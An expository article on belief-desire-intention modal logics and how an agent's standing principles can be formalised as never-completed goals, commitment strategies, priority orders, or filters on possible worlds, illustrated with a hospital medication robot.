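# Principles as constraints on possible worlds in belief-desire-intention logics

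## Beliefs, desires, intentions and principles in possible-worlds logic

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics are formal languages for describing what an agent, human or machine, believes, wants and has committed to doing. They are a kind of modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with expressions such as "necessarily", "always" and "believes that". A BDI logic has one operator each for belief, desire and intention, and usually several more for time.

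Belief-desire-intention logics grew out of the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, explain that a desire is only a potential influence on what someone does, while an intention controls conduct. For example, a person who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow cancels other plans and packs a laptop. Intentions also resist reconsideration, because nobody has time to work out the best plan again at every moment. Phil Cohen and Hector Levesque turned these ideas into a logic in 1990, defining intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave intention its own operator in 1991. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, also describe an air-traffic management system that uses the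 same three attitudes and was then being tested at Sydney airport.

A principle is a requirement that guides an agent's choices across situations and still applies after the agent has met it. An example is "Never give a dose on an unverified prescription." The standard BDI logics have no operator for principles, so anyone adding one has to build it from their existing parts.

### Worlds and attitudes

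A possible world is one complete way things could be. For example, suppose a hospital robot hands out medicine, and one patient is due one dose at eight o'clock on a single evening. Three facts matter: whether the robot gives the dose (d), whether a pharmacist verified the prescription before eight (v), and whether the record the robot files afterwards is truthful (t). These facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete courses of events, or histories, each of which can stand for a possible world.

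| History | Dose given (d) | Prescription verified (v) | Record truthful (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | yes | yes |
| h2 | yes | yes | no |
| h3 | yes | no | yes |
| h4 | yes | no | no |
| h5 | no | yes | yes |
| h6 | no | yes | no |
| h7 | no | no | yes |
| h8 | no | no | no |

An accessibility relation links a situation to the worlds that matter for one attitude. For belief, these are the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes, and the agent believes φ if φ holds in all of them. Suppose the robot has checked the pharmacy log, found no verification, and not yet acted. Its belief-accessible histories are h3, h4, h7 and h8. The robot believes that the prescription is unverified, because v is false in all four. It has no belief either way about whether it will give the dose, because it does so in only two of them.

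Written out for a world w at a moment m, where B(w, m) is the set of belief-accessible worlds, the condition is:

BEL(φ) holds in w at m if and only if φ holds at m in every world in B(w, m).

Goals and intentions work the same way, each with its own relation. GOAL(φ) holds if φ is true in every goal-accessible world, and INTEND(φ) holds if φ is true in every intention-accessible world, meaning every world the agent has committed itself to trying to bring about. If the robot's goal-accessible histories were h3 and h7, it would have the goal of a truthful record and no goal about the dose. "Believes" and "wants" are technical terms here. Singh, Rao and Georgeff explain in *Formal Methods in DAI* that such attributions describe an agent's state without regard to how its builders implemented it.

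Writers on these logics use "desire" and "goal" almost interchangeably, but goals are the desires that an agent has chosen. Although desires can conflict with one another, Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, require goals to be consistent and the agent to believe they are achievable. That paper uses the operator GOAL, which a later paper replaces with DES.

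Some properties follow from the form of the truth condition alone. If φ and "if φ then ψ" both hold in every accessible world, then ψ does too, so beliefs, goals and intentions are each closed under implication. The agent also believes, wants and intends every logical truth, a known defect called logical omniscience. Consistency needs the extra requirement that at least one world be accessible, because otherwise every formula, including contradictions, would trivially hold in all accessible worlds. For belief, Rao and Georgeff add introspection, which means that if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ, and if it does not believe φ, it believes that it does not believe φ.

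Closure has awkward results for desires in particular. An agent whose goal is "a plane ticket and a hotel room" automatically has the goal of a plane ticket, even if a ticket without a room is worthless to it. Other models of desire avoid this. In *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2010) give desires degrees between 0 and 1. In their worked example, an academic wants the ticket and the room together to degree 0.75 and either one alone to degree 0.

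### Worlds as trees of futures

Cohen and Levesque treat each possible world as a single line of events. An agent may be unsure which line it is on, but the line itself contains no choices. In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 model, each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and a point in a given world is called a situation. The branches from each point represent the actions open to the agent there. The model labels success and failure separately because a failed attempt also changes the world. A thief who tries and fails to rob a bank is in a different position from one who never tried.

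The model represents an agent's uncertainty about how things stand with several belief-accessible worlds, and its available choices with several branches within each world. In the 2013 online edition of *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff show how to convert a decision tree into this form. They take a chance node, make a copy of the tree for each of its outcomes, delete the node, and repeat until only decision nodes remain. Each resulting copy is one possible world.

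In the robot's case, the pharmacist controls verification, and the robot controls the dose and the record. The eight histories therefore form two trees of four branches each. The verified tree contains h1, h2, h5 and h6, and the unverified tree contains h3, h4, h7 and h8. Both trees are belief-accessible until the robot checks the log, after which only one is.

Formulas about trees combine two pairs of operators. *Inevitable* means "on all futures from this point", and *optional* means "on some future from this point". Along a single future, ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". Rao and Georgeff illustrate the four combinations with everyday sentences.

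| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| optional ◇p | on some future, p eventually holds | John may one day visit London |
| optional □p | on some future, p always holds | Mary may live in Australia for good |
| inevitable ◇p | on all futures, p eventually holds | The world will come to an end |
| inevitable □p | on all futures, p always holds | One plus one is two |

Other authors write E and A for *optional* and *inevitable*, and F and G for ◇ and □. Singh and colleagues use this notation to describe a man who wants to win the lottery on every future, intends to buy a ticket on some future, and does not believe that he will win on every future: Des AF *win* ∧ Int EF *buy* ∧ ¬Bel AF *win*. The important operator for principles is □, because a standing requirement applies at every point of a history and is never completed.

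A sub-world is a tree with some of its futures removed and everything else unchanged. In the deliberation paper, Rao and Georgeff describe the step from belief to goal to intention as successive pruning of such trees, and illustrate it with Phil, a member of the House of Representatives. Phil can stand for his House seat again, stand for the Senate, or retire, and he can commission an opinion poll before deciding. He has four belief-accessible worlds, one for each combination of the poll's answer and the Senate result. All four include a branch where he retires, but his goal-accessible worlds leave it out because he does not seriously consider retiring. He values winning a Senate seat at 300, keeping the House seat at 200 and losing the Senate race at 100. Applying a decision rule, such as maximising expected value, to the remaining branches gives the best courses of action, which make up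 the intention-accessible worlds.

Intentions are the attitude that the 1991 model ties to behaviour. One axiom, INTEND(does(e)) → does(e), requires an agent that intends a single basic action to perform or at least attempt it. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might reasonably put an action off. The axiom also allows the agent to do things it does not intend, so a robot whose intentions all respect its principles could still give an unverified dose by accident. Ruling this out requires the further assumption that the agent performs only intentional actions.

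### What an agent may want, given what it believes

A further condition, called a realism condition, connects the worlds an agent wants to the worlds it thinks possible. Rao and Georgeff combined the possible relations between sets of worlds with the possible relations between trees and got twelve BDI systems. They said no single system was correct for all agents. Three of the realism conditions have names.

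| Condition | Requirement on worlds | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every goal-accessible world is belief-accessible | BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ) |
| Strong realism | Every belief-accessible world has a goal-accessible sub-world | GOAL(α) → BEL(α), where α concerns options |
| Weak realism | At least one world is both belief- and goal-accessible | GOAL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ) |

Realism, Cohen and Levesque's condition, allows an agent to want something it regards as merely possible, but not something it believes to be false. A robot unsure about the prescription can pick out the histories in which v holds and so have v as a goal without believing v. The problem is that whatever holds in all the belief-accessible worlds also holds in the goal-accessible ones, so an agent that believes the sun will rise must have sunrise as a goal. If a patient wants a tooth filled and is certain that the filling will hurt,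 the pain becomes a goal as well. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention weakens this result, but Rao and Georgeff object that it does so only if the patient at some point stops believing that the filling will hurt.

Strong realism, the condition in Rao and Georgeff's 1991 model, reverses the implication so that it runs from goals to beliefs: GOAL(α) → BEL(α). Here α is any formula that asserts that options exist without asserting that anything is inevitable. If the robot has the goal that it can eventually give the dose, it must believe that it can: GOAL(optional ◇d) → BEL(optional ◇d). It may also have inevitable ◇d as a goal while believing that some futures contain no dose, because adopting the goal means excluding those futures. It can believe that the sun will rise without having that as a goal. But it cannot have an option as a goal if it is unsure that the option exists. Suppose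 that in the afternoon the robot does not know whether a pharmacist is on duty, so one belief-accessible world has a branch leading to verification and another has none. Then optional ◇v cannot be among its goals. Similarly, the robot can intend an option only if it has that option as a goal.

Strong realism requires each belief-accessible world to have a matching goal-accessible world, but it allows extra goal-accessible worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible. In the example of the painful filling, one extra world with a filling and no pain is enough to stop pain from being a goal. However, the patient's goals then include a scenario that the patient considers impossible. In the deliberation paper, every goal-accessible world must also be a sub-world of a belief-accessible one. This removes the extra worlds, so pain becomes a goal again. Rao and Georgeff call this two-way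 condition very strong and refer to their other papers for ways of relaxing it.

Weak realism requires only that the two sets overlap. The agent can want an option it is unsure of and need not want what it believes inevitable, but it cannot want φ while believing ¬φ. Meyer and colleagues credit a condition of this kind to David Sadek. Despite the names, strong realism does not imply weak realism. A robot with the goal inevitable ◇d and the belief that a dose is not inevitable satisfies strong realism but violates weak realism, since no single world could make both formulas true. Authors also use the names differently, and Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition.

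One test for choosing among the three is Bratman's asymmetry thesis. A rational agent should not intend what it believes it will not do, but it may intend something without being sure that it will succeed. In da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's version for goals, inconsistency between goals and beliefs is not allowed, but incompleteness is. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) found that Cohen and Levesque's proposal captured some of the thesis but left some side-effect problems unsolved, while their own earlier proposal solved all the side-effect problems but captured only a weak form of the thesis. Their 1995 paper reports that overlapping sets of worlds satisfy all the requirements. This is a good argument for weak realism as a general-purpose condition, though strong realism's picture of pruned trees is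 easier to work with.

None of the three conditions allows an agent to have a goal that it believes will fail in every future. This matters for principles. If the robot comes to believe that a software fault will corrupt tonight's record whatever it does, then a truthful record cannot be one of its goals, however firmly its designers meant it to care about honesty.

### What a principle is

A principle, as defined at the start, has two features. It is standing, so it applies across situations and stays in force after the agent satisfies it. It also guides choice, so it affects which courses of action the agent will take. Several familiar notions have one of these features or nearly have both.

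A desire favours an outcome but does not commit the agent to pursuing it. The agent weighs it when deliberating, it may conflict with other desires, and the agent can rationally leave it unsatisfied. An agent that treated "no dose without verification" as a desire could decide to give an unverified dose for the sake of the patient's comfort.

Intentions settle what an agent will do, but they are supposed to end. On Bratman's account, an agent gives up an intention when it has achieved it, when it believes that it cannot achieve it, or when it abandons the larger intention that this one served. To exclude procrastination, Rao and Georgeff add the axiom INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ), which means that on every future the agent eventually drops the intention. They acknowledge that the axiom also covers intentions to maintain a condition, and suggest restricting it to actions if that is a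 problem. It is a serious problem for principles, because a robot that held "no dose without verification" as an ordinary intention in this system would be certain to give it up. Singh and colleagues note that intentions to maintain a condition are useful in reasoning about safety, but for lack of space they define only intentions to achieve something.

In Bratman's philosophy, the concept closest to a principle is a policy, a lasting intention to do something whenever a certain kind of occasion arises, such as fastening one's seat belt whenever one drives. People form policies about their own conduct and can set one aside on an unusual occasion without giving it up. A principle may instead be installed by a designer, and its definition leaves open whether it allows exceptions.

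A norm is a requirement that a group, employer or legal system places on an agent, and it applies even if the agent ignores it. If a hospital requires verification but a robot never consults the requirement, the robot is subject to the norm but has no corresponding principle. It acquires one when the requirement starts to shape its choices. Logics of norms have obligation operators, which standard BDI logics lack.

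BDI logics also have no operator for principles. The 1991 language has BEL, GOAL and INTEND. The language of *Formal Methods in DAI* has operators for belief, desire, intention and know-how, which covers what an agent can reliably bring about. The two obvious ways to represent a principle are therefore as a formula with □ inside the goal operator or as a restriction on the set of worlds or histories from which the agent chooses.

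The medication robot has two principles. Principle 1, d → v, allows a dose only if the prescription has been verified. Principle 2, t, requires the record to be truthful. Principle 1 excludes h3 and h4, leaving six histories, four of which satisfy it because they contain no dose. Principle 2 excludes every history with a false record. Only h1, h5 and h7 satisfy both principles, and of these only h1 includes a dose. In h5, the robot gives no medicine to a patient with a verified prescription and records this truthfully, so it breaks neither principle. To prefer h1 to h5, the robot also needs a goal of treating patients.

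A robot can exclude a history from choice without believing that it will not happen. Both h3 and h4 can stay belief-accessible, and they should, since a robot that was certain it would never give an unverified dose would have no reason to check the log. What the robot knows also affects how much the principles restrict it. They permit h1 and h5 in the verified tree, but only h7 in the unverified tree. A robot that has read the log knows which tree it is in and can give the dose whenever the prescription has been verified. If the log is unavailable, giving the dose might lead to h3, while withholding it and truthfully recording that it was withheld leads to h5 or h7, both of which are permitted. To be sure of keeping its principles, the robot must then withhold the dose, even on evenings when the pharmacist has verified the prescription.

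## Principles written as goals that are never completed

A designer can write a principle φ as a goal by putting □ ("always") inside the goal operator. In branching time, this gives GOAL(inevitable □φ), which means that φ holds at every point of every future in the goal-accessible worlds. In Cohen and Levesque's linear time, where each world has only one future, GOAL(□φ) is enough. Both are maintenance goals, because the agent tries to keep φ true rather than bring it about.

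The medication robot works on many evenings, so its principles must be read as covering all of them. Let d mean that the robot is giving a dose at a given moment, v that a pharmacist has verified the prescription for the dose due then, and t that any record the robot is filing then is truthful. Principle 1 becomes GOAL(inevitable □(d → v)) and Principle 2 becomes GOAL(inevitable □t). At noon, when the robot gives no medicine, d is false, so d → v is true and the robot complies with Principle 1 without doing anything. But it never finishes complying, because it could always give a later dose without verification.

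### Why a principle is not an achievement goal

Khan and Lespérance, in *A Logical Account of Prioritized Goals and their Dynamics*, note that many logical accounts of goals cover only achievement goals, which an agent can complete. The best-known definitions of such goals come from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They start with "later", which means "not now, but eventually":

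LATER(φ) = ¬φ ∧ ◇φ

An agent has φ as an achievement goal if it wants φ to become true later and believes that φ is false now:

A-GOAL(φ) = GOAL(LATER(φ)) ∧ BEL(¬φ)

A robot that believes it is complying with "no dose without verification" does not believe that the requirement is false, so the second condition fails and the robot cannot have the requirement as an achievement goal. Putting "always" inside the definition creates a worse problem. A-GOAL(□φ) contains GOAL(¬□φ ∧ ◇□φ), which means that in every goal-accessible world φ fails at some point and later holds permanently. A robot that has this goal and is complying now would want to give at least one unverified dose before verifying every dose from then on.

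A persistent goal is an achievement goal with a rule about when the agent may drop it:

P-GOAL(φ) = GOAL(LATER(φ)) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), ¬GOAL(LATER(φ)))

BEFORE(α, β) means that if β ever comes true, α has come true by then. The agent therefore keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved φ or that φ will never be true. Rao and Georgeff describe this as fanatical commitment. Cohen and Levesque define intentions as special persistent goals. For example, an agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it.

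The requirement to believe that φ is false causes problems even for ordinary actions. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, discuss Munindar Singh's objection that an agent could not intentionally do the same type of action twice in a row, because after the first time it no longer believes that it has not done it. They respond by attaching an expected outcome to each intention, so that a lumberjack who swings an axe repeatedly intends a deeper cut each time. This works for a robot that gives the same medicine to two patients, since treating the second patient is a new outcome. It does not work for a principle, because the outcome is the same on every occasion and already holds. Herzig and Longin (2004), in *C&L intention revisited*, argue for other reasons that Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention is too strong, and propose a weaker one.

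A persistent version of a standing goal has to leave out the conditions that make φ false now. What remains is the goal itself and the rule about dropping it:

GOAL(□φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(¬□φ), ¬GOAL(□φ))

The agent keeps the goal □φ at least until it believes that φ will fail at some point. There is no clause about believing that it has achieved the goal, because the goal of keeping φ true is never completed. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism condition, whatever the agent believes is also true in its goal-accessible worlds. The agent must therefore drop the goal once it believes that φ will fail, since keeping it would give the agent the contradictory goals □φ and ¬□φ.

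### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. This distinction is independent of the one between standing goals and goals that an agent can complete. A robot that always keeps its battery above 20 percent so that it can finish its rounds has a standing goal that is instrumental. Finishing a painting can be a terminal goal even though the painter can complete it.

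Cohen and Levesque model the instrumental case as a persistent goal relative to a reason. The agent can drop this goal on the same grounds as an ordinary persistent goal, and also if it believes the reason no longer holds. Suppose the robot requires verification because verification prevents harmful doses. If it comes to believe that a certain doctor never makes mistakes, it may stop requiring verification for that doctor's prescriptions. If verification is a terminal goal, that belief gives the robot no grounds for dropping the requirement.

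A terminal goal has no "relative to" clause because there is no further reason whose failure could allow the agent to drop the goal. One could keep the clause and use a logical truth as the reason, but the clause would have no effect. An agent with consistent beliefs can never believe that a logical truth is false.

An agent keeps an instrumental principle only while it believes the reason for it, so a mistaken or manipulated belief about the doctor is enough to make the robot drop the principle. A terminal principle does not depend on such beliefs, so the robot keeps it even when the reason for it no longer applies. If the hospital installs a better check that makes the pharmacist's verification pointless, the robot still withholds medicine until a pharmacist has looked at the prescription.

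Many robots will need both terminal and instrumental goals. A robot with verification as a terminal goal still needs instrumental goals such as sending the prescription to the pharmacy by seven o'clock. In *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance develop a logic that covers such subgoals. In *Rational Agents*, Khan (2018) includes a separate action for adopting one goal relative to another. The robot can then replace the seven o'clock deadline with a better arrangement without changing the principle.

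### When an agent may drop a principle

Rao and Georgeff give intention its own operator, so they can write rules about dropping an intention as separate axioms. They call these rules commitment strategies and define three. Each sets a condition that must be met before an agent may drop its intention that φ eventually come true on every future.

- **Blind commitment:** INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ))
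- **Single-minded commitment:** INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))
- **Open-minded commitment:** INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

The formula α U β means α holds until β does. Rao and Georgeff use a weak "until", which allows α to hold forever if β never comes true. The blind agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. The single-minded agent may also give up when it no longer believes success is an option, and the open-minded agent when success is no longer one of its goals.

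Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent eventually believes it has succeeded. Blind commitment uses a weak "until", so the agent either comes to believe it has succeeded or keeps the intention forever. Their axiom against procrastination rules out the second case, because it says that an agent eventually drops every intention. But a principle requires the agent to keep the intention forever.

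Adapting the strategies to "always φ" means replacing ◇ with □ and removing BEL(φ). If BEL(φ) stayed in, the robot could drop "always verify" as soon as it believed it was complying at that moment. Replacing BEL(φ) with BEL(inevitable □φ) would release the robot once it believed that no breach was possible any more. A robot that trusted a new lock on the medicine cabinet could then abandon the principle, and would have no commitment left if the lock failed.

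| Strategy | Version for "always φ" | When the agent may drop the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | INTEND(inevitable □φ) → inevitable □ INTEND(inevitable □φ) | Never |
| Single-minded | INTEND(inevitable □φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable □φ) U ¬BEL(optional □φ)) | When it no longer believes that it has a future in which φ always holds |
| Open-minded | INTEND(inevitable □φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable □φ) U ¬GOAL(optional □φ)) | When having such a future is no longer one of its goals |

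The blind version contradicts the axiom against procrastination. If both held for standing intentions, no agent could have a standing intention, because the agent would have to keep it forever and also drop it. Restricting the axiom to actions, as Rao and Georgeff suggest, removes the contradiction.

Blind commitment also restricts what the agent can believe. Under strong realism, an agent that intends always to keep a principle must believe that it can, so a blindly committed robot would have to keep believing this whatever evidence it sees. This is harmless for Principle 1 as long as the robot controls the dispenser, because it can always comply by withholding the dose. It is dangerous for Principle 2, because a software fault can make a truthful record impossible and the robot would be unable to recognise this. Blind commitment therefore suits prohibitions on the agent's own actions better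 than requirements that depend on its surroundings.

Single-minded commitment avoids this forced optimism, but its release condition, ¬BEL(optional □φ), is met even when the agent is only unsure whether it can comply. The agent need not believe that compliance is impossible. Suppose the robot suspects that a fault may corrupt tonight's record, so that one of its belief-accessible worlds has no future in which all its records are truthful. It then no longer believes that it can always be truthful, so it may drop Principle 2, and under strong realism it must. It can keep the principle while in doubt only under a different link between belief and intention, such as weak realism.

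A single record that the robot cannot get right also makes the goal □t (always being truthful) unattainable, and the robot then loses its intention to be truthful on the remaining evenings. A designer can limit the damage by giving the robot a separate intention for each evening, so that a fault on Monday removes only Monday's intention. Rao and Georgeff's axioms do not restore the principle after the fault, because they cover how long an agent keeps its intentions, not how it forms new ones.

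Under open-minded commitment, whether an agent keeps a principle depends entirely on what governs its goals. If the robot can stop wanting truthful records, it can also stop intending them. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It may change its goals, but it does not reconsider a means once committed to it. For principles the reverse seems better, with the robot firmly committed to truthful records but open-minded about which software produces them.

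Keeping an intention is also different from acting on it. Cohen and Levesque prove that a persistent goal will eventually come true if the agent's beliefs about it are always correct and the agent does not come to believe it impossible before dropping it. Creel and colleagues report Singh's objection that this result holds even if the agent does nothing. Rao and Georgeff make a similar criticism of their own first theorems, which hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They then prove a further result for single-minded agents that perform only intentional actions and do not lose relevant beliefs as they act. A robot with a principle must perform only intentional actions at every step, because a single unintended dose would violate a principle that must always hold.

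### Principles at the top of a priority order

Under the commitment strategies, an agent can only keep an intention or drop it. Some later work also lets the agent set a goal aside and return to it. For example, *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* describes an agent language with separate operations for suspending and aborting both accomplishment and monitoring goals.

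Khan and Lespérance get a similar effect by ranking goals. An agent in their logic has a goal at each of several priority levels. When a goal conflicts with a higher one or with what the agent knows, it becomes inactive, but the agent keeps it. The agent's chosen goals, which are also its intentions, are always consistent with each other and with its knowledge. The logic evaluates goals on infinite paths, which serve the same role as histories.

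The agent finds its chosen goals by working down from the top level. It starts with the paths compatible with its knowledge and keeps those that satisfy the highest goal. From these it keeps the ones that also satisfy the next goal, and so on. If a goal would leave no paths, the agent skips that level and continues with the paths it had. Whatever holds on all the remaining paths is a chosen goal. Khan calls the result the "prioritized intersection" of the agent's goals.

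The robot's choice on a single evening illustrates this. As in histories h1 to h8, d, v and t describe the whole evening. Principle 1 has the highest priority, Principle 2 has the next highest, and giving the dose has the lowest.

| Level | Goal | Histories left if the robot knows v is true | Histories left if the robot knows v is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | h1, h2, h5, h6 | h3, h4, h7, h8 |
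| 1 | d → v | h1, h2, h5, h6 | h7, h8 |
| 2 | t | h1, h5 | h7 |
| 3 | d | h1 | h7 (goal inactive) |

If the pharmacist has verified the prescription, the robot gives the dose and files a truthful record. Otherwise, it withholds the dose and truthfully records that it did so. The robot still has the goal of giving the dose, but that goal is inactive. If the pharmacist verifies the prescription at ten to eight, the robot recomputes its chosen goals, which once again include giving the dose.

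The order of the goals affects whether a principle applies. If the dose is the top goal and there is no verification, the first step leaves h3 and h4. Principle 1 would exclude both, so it becomes inactive. Principle 2 then leaves h3, in which the robot gives an unverified dose and records it truthfully. A principle in the middle of the list applies only if at least one of the histories left by the goals above complies with it. A principle at the top overrides all the goals below it, however many there are. It therefore resembles a filter, which removes histories before the agent considers any goals. But even a principle at the top can become inactive if the agent knows that it cannot comply.

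The method also has a weakness when the agent's knowledge is incomplete. If the robot cannot read the log, all eight histories are compatible with what it knows, and the three goals reduce them to h1. The robot's chosen goals now include v, although only the pharmacist can make v true. If the robot gives the dose and the prescription is unverified, it ends up in h3 or h4 and has broken its highest principle. The best possible history is a poor guide to action when the agent cannot bring it about, so the robot also needs a rule for choosing actions that are safe in every case it considers possible.

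Khan distinguishes "optimizing" agents, which always try to improve their intentions, from "committed" agents, which keep the intentions they have even when they get the chance to pursue a conflicting goal of higher priority. This commitment can be harmful when the higher-priority goal is a principle. Suppose a network fault makes accurate records impossible, and the robot adopts a plan to finish its round using placeholder entries. When the network recovers, an optimizing robot returns to accurate records, while a committed one may go on filing placeholders until it finishes the round. Ranking a principle first is therefore not enough if an agent can commit to something else while it is unable to follow the principle. The ranking can also change, which is one way of revising a principle.

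### Wanting a principle without wanting its side effects

Pharmacists take time to verify prescriptions, and patients have to wait while they do. In some BDI logics, a robot that wants verification and believes this also wants the patient to wait. If q stands for "the patient waits", the argument runs as follows:

1. The robot has the goal that the prescription is verified: GOAL(v).
2. It believes that if the prescription is verified, the patient waits: BEL(v → q).
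3. By realism, whatever it believes is also a goal: GOAL(v → q).
4. Goals are closed under implication: GOAL(q).

The side-effect problem also arises with standing goals. Suppose the robot has the goal that patients receive medicine only if it has been verified, GOAL(□(d → v)), and believes that verification always means the patient has waited, BEL(□(v → q)). Then the robot also has the goal that every patient who receives medicine has waited for it, GOAL(□(d → q)). On Bratman's account, someone who intends an outcome looks for ways to bring it about and tries again if the first attempt fails. The robot should do this for verification but not for waiting.

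Principles depend on step 4, so simply giving it up would be a mistake. A robot with the goals d → v and d should also have the goal v, or Principle 1 would never lead it to seek verification. The difficulty is keeping this consequence while avoiding the patient's wait.

Cohen and Levesque's reply relies on persistence. If q were a persistent goal, the robot would keep it until it believed that the patient had waited or never would. But if the robot stops believing that verification causes a wait, it may stop wanting the wait without believing either of these things, so the wait was not a persistent goal. As with the painful filling, the reply fails if the robot never stops believing that verification takes time. It also leaves the plain GOAL operator unchanged, so the robot still wants the wait in the weaker sense. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the side-effect problem remains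 in both the original theory and their revision.

Strong realism blocks step 3, but it does so by allowing a goal-accessible world that the robot considers impossible, one in which verification takes no time. The robot can still use the belief when it plans. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a dental patient who expects pain brings a strong painkiller. The robot could similarly send prescriptions to the pharmacy earlier in the day. Goals also remain closed under implication. Rao and Georgeff mention that a different semantics, Brian Chellas's minimal models, would let the logic drop this closure, but the logic would also lose the useful inference from d → v and d to v.

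Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a logic of intention should reject more than this, because an agent may intend φ and not ψ even when the two are true in exactly the same possible worlds. One of their examples is a patient whose treatment reduces the chance of losing his teeth from certainty to 50 percent. He intends to save his teeth with a 50 percent chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50 percent chance. In another, a citizen intends to pay her taxes, knowing that the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. Given this custom, "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go to ceremonies" are true in the same worlds, but she intends only the first. A logic that makes such distinctions is called hyperintensional.

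Their explanation is that people intend only what they believe they control. The patient controls whether he has the treatment, but not the risk that remains after it. They also reject solutions based on limited reasoning or awareness, because the patient and the citizen fully understand the consequences, so ignorance cannot explain why the two do not intend those consequences.

The logic builds on a 2023 proposal by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, who treat an intention as an answer to the question "what to do?" They represent this decision problem by dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete solution. An agent intends only what is true in all the worlds where it carries out its intentions and also bears on its decision problem. Khaitovich and Özgün object that these divisions are too coarse. They describe a ticket clerk who has to find the ticket for train (2;13) in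 a pile of 48. Only this train leaves platform 2 at 13:00, so dividing the worlds by train number gives the same groups as dividing them by platform and time. But the clerk intends to hand over the right ticket and has no intention about platforms or times.

Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects rather than as groups of worlds. In their model, a function s assigns to each sentence the problems it helps to solve. The agent intends φ in world w if φ is true in every world where the agent's intentions in w are satisfied and the problem it faces in w belongs to s(φ). Two sentences can be true in the same worlds and still help to solve different problems. The logic keeps a restricted form of closure, in which an agent that intends φ also intends any necessary consequence of φ that helps to solve its problem. The logic is also sound and complete, which means that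 its axioms prove all and only the formulas valid in these models.

For the robot, this gives the right result if verification is part of its decision problem and the patient's wait is not. It can intend the dose and intend that any dose is verified, and it then also intends verification. It does not intend the wait, even if the wait is a necessary consequence. The result depends on what the designer includes in the decision problem. A sentence helps to solve a problem only if each of its parts does, so the robot cannot intend d → v unless v is part of its problem. If the designer includes only what the robot controls directly, namely the dose and the record, the robot intends neither the wait nor Principle 1. The designer could include verification on the grounds that the robot can request it. But a robot that also schedules the ward's rounds might have waiting times in its problem too,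 and then it would intend the wait. Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control to future work.

Other limits affect principles more directly. An agent that intends φ ∧ ψ still intends φ and ψ separately, so the problem of the plane ticket and the hotel room remains. The logic has no belief operator. Its intention operator applies only to sentences without temporal operators, so it cannot express an intention that φ always holds. A designer could use a single letter p for "every dose is verified", but would then have to add, for each evening, that p necessarily implies d → v for that evening, because the logic does not otherwise connect p to any particular dose.

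## Principles written as filters on possible worlds

A filter represents a principle as a set of permitted worlds instead of a formula that the agent wants to be true. The set P contains the histories in which the agent keeps all its principles throughout, and the agent may choose only among these. For the medication robot on a single evening, P = {h1, h5, h7}, the three histories that satisfy both of its principles. Adding a principle can never enlarge P, and P is empty if no history satisfies all the principles.

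The set P has no effect until a designer decides which part of the BDI model it restricts. That decision affects what the robot believes as well as what it does.

### Where a filter can act

Suppose again that the robot has found no verification in the log and has not yet acted. Its belief-accessible histories before any filtering are then h3, h4, h7 and h8.

| What the filter restricts | Histories left | Result |
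|---|---|---|
| All worlds in the model | Only h1, h5 and h7 exist, and the robot believes in h7 | No agent in the model can even suspect a breach |
| Belief-accessible worlds | Beliefs: h7 | The robot believes that it will keep its principles |
| Goal-accessible worlds | Beliefs: h3, h4, h7, h8. Goals: h7 | The robot knows it could break its principles but does not want to |
| Intention-accessible worlds | Beliefs: h3, h4, h7, h8. Goals: for example h3, h7. Intentions: h7 | The robot may be drawn to an unverified dose but does not intend one |

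Removing the forbidden histories from the whole model makes d → v and t true in every world that remains. The robot and every other agent in the model then believe, want and intend both principles, just as they do every logical truth. If an auditor suspects the robot of filing a false record, the model contains no world in which the suspicion is correct. Filtering the whole model is reasonable only if a breach really is impossible, for example because the medicine cabinet stays locked until a pharmacist signs.

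Filtering the belief-accessible worlds makes the robot believe that it never breaks its principles. This corrupts its reasoning about evidence, even if the robot is reliable. Suppose the log is unavailable and a counter on the dispenser shows that a dose has gone out. The evidence fits h1, h2, h3 and h4, but the filter leaves only h1. The robot concludes that a pharmacist verified the prescription, only because it believes it never gives unverified doses. If the log then comes back and shows no verification, the evidence leaves h3 and h4, the filter removes both, and the robot believes every formula, including contradictions.

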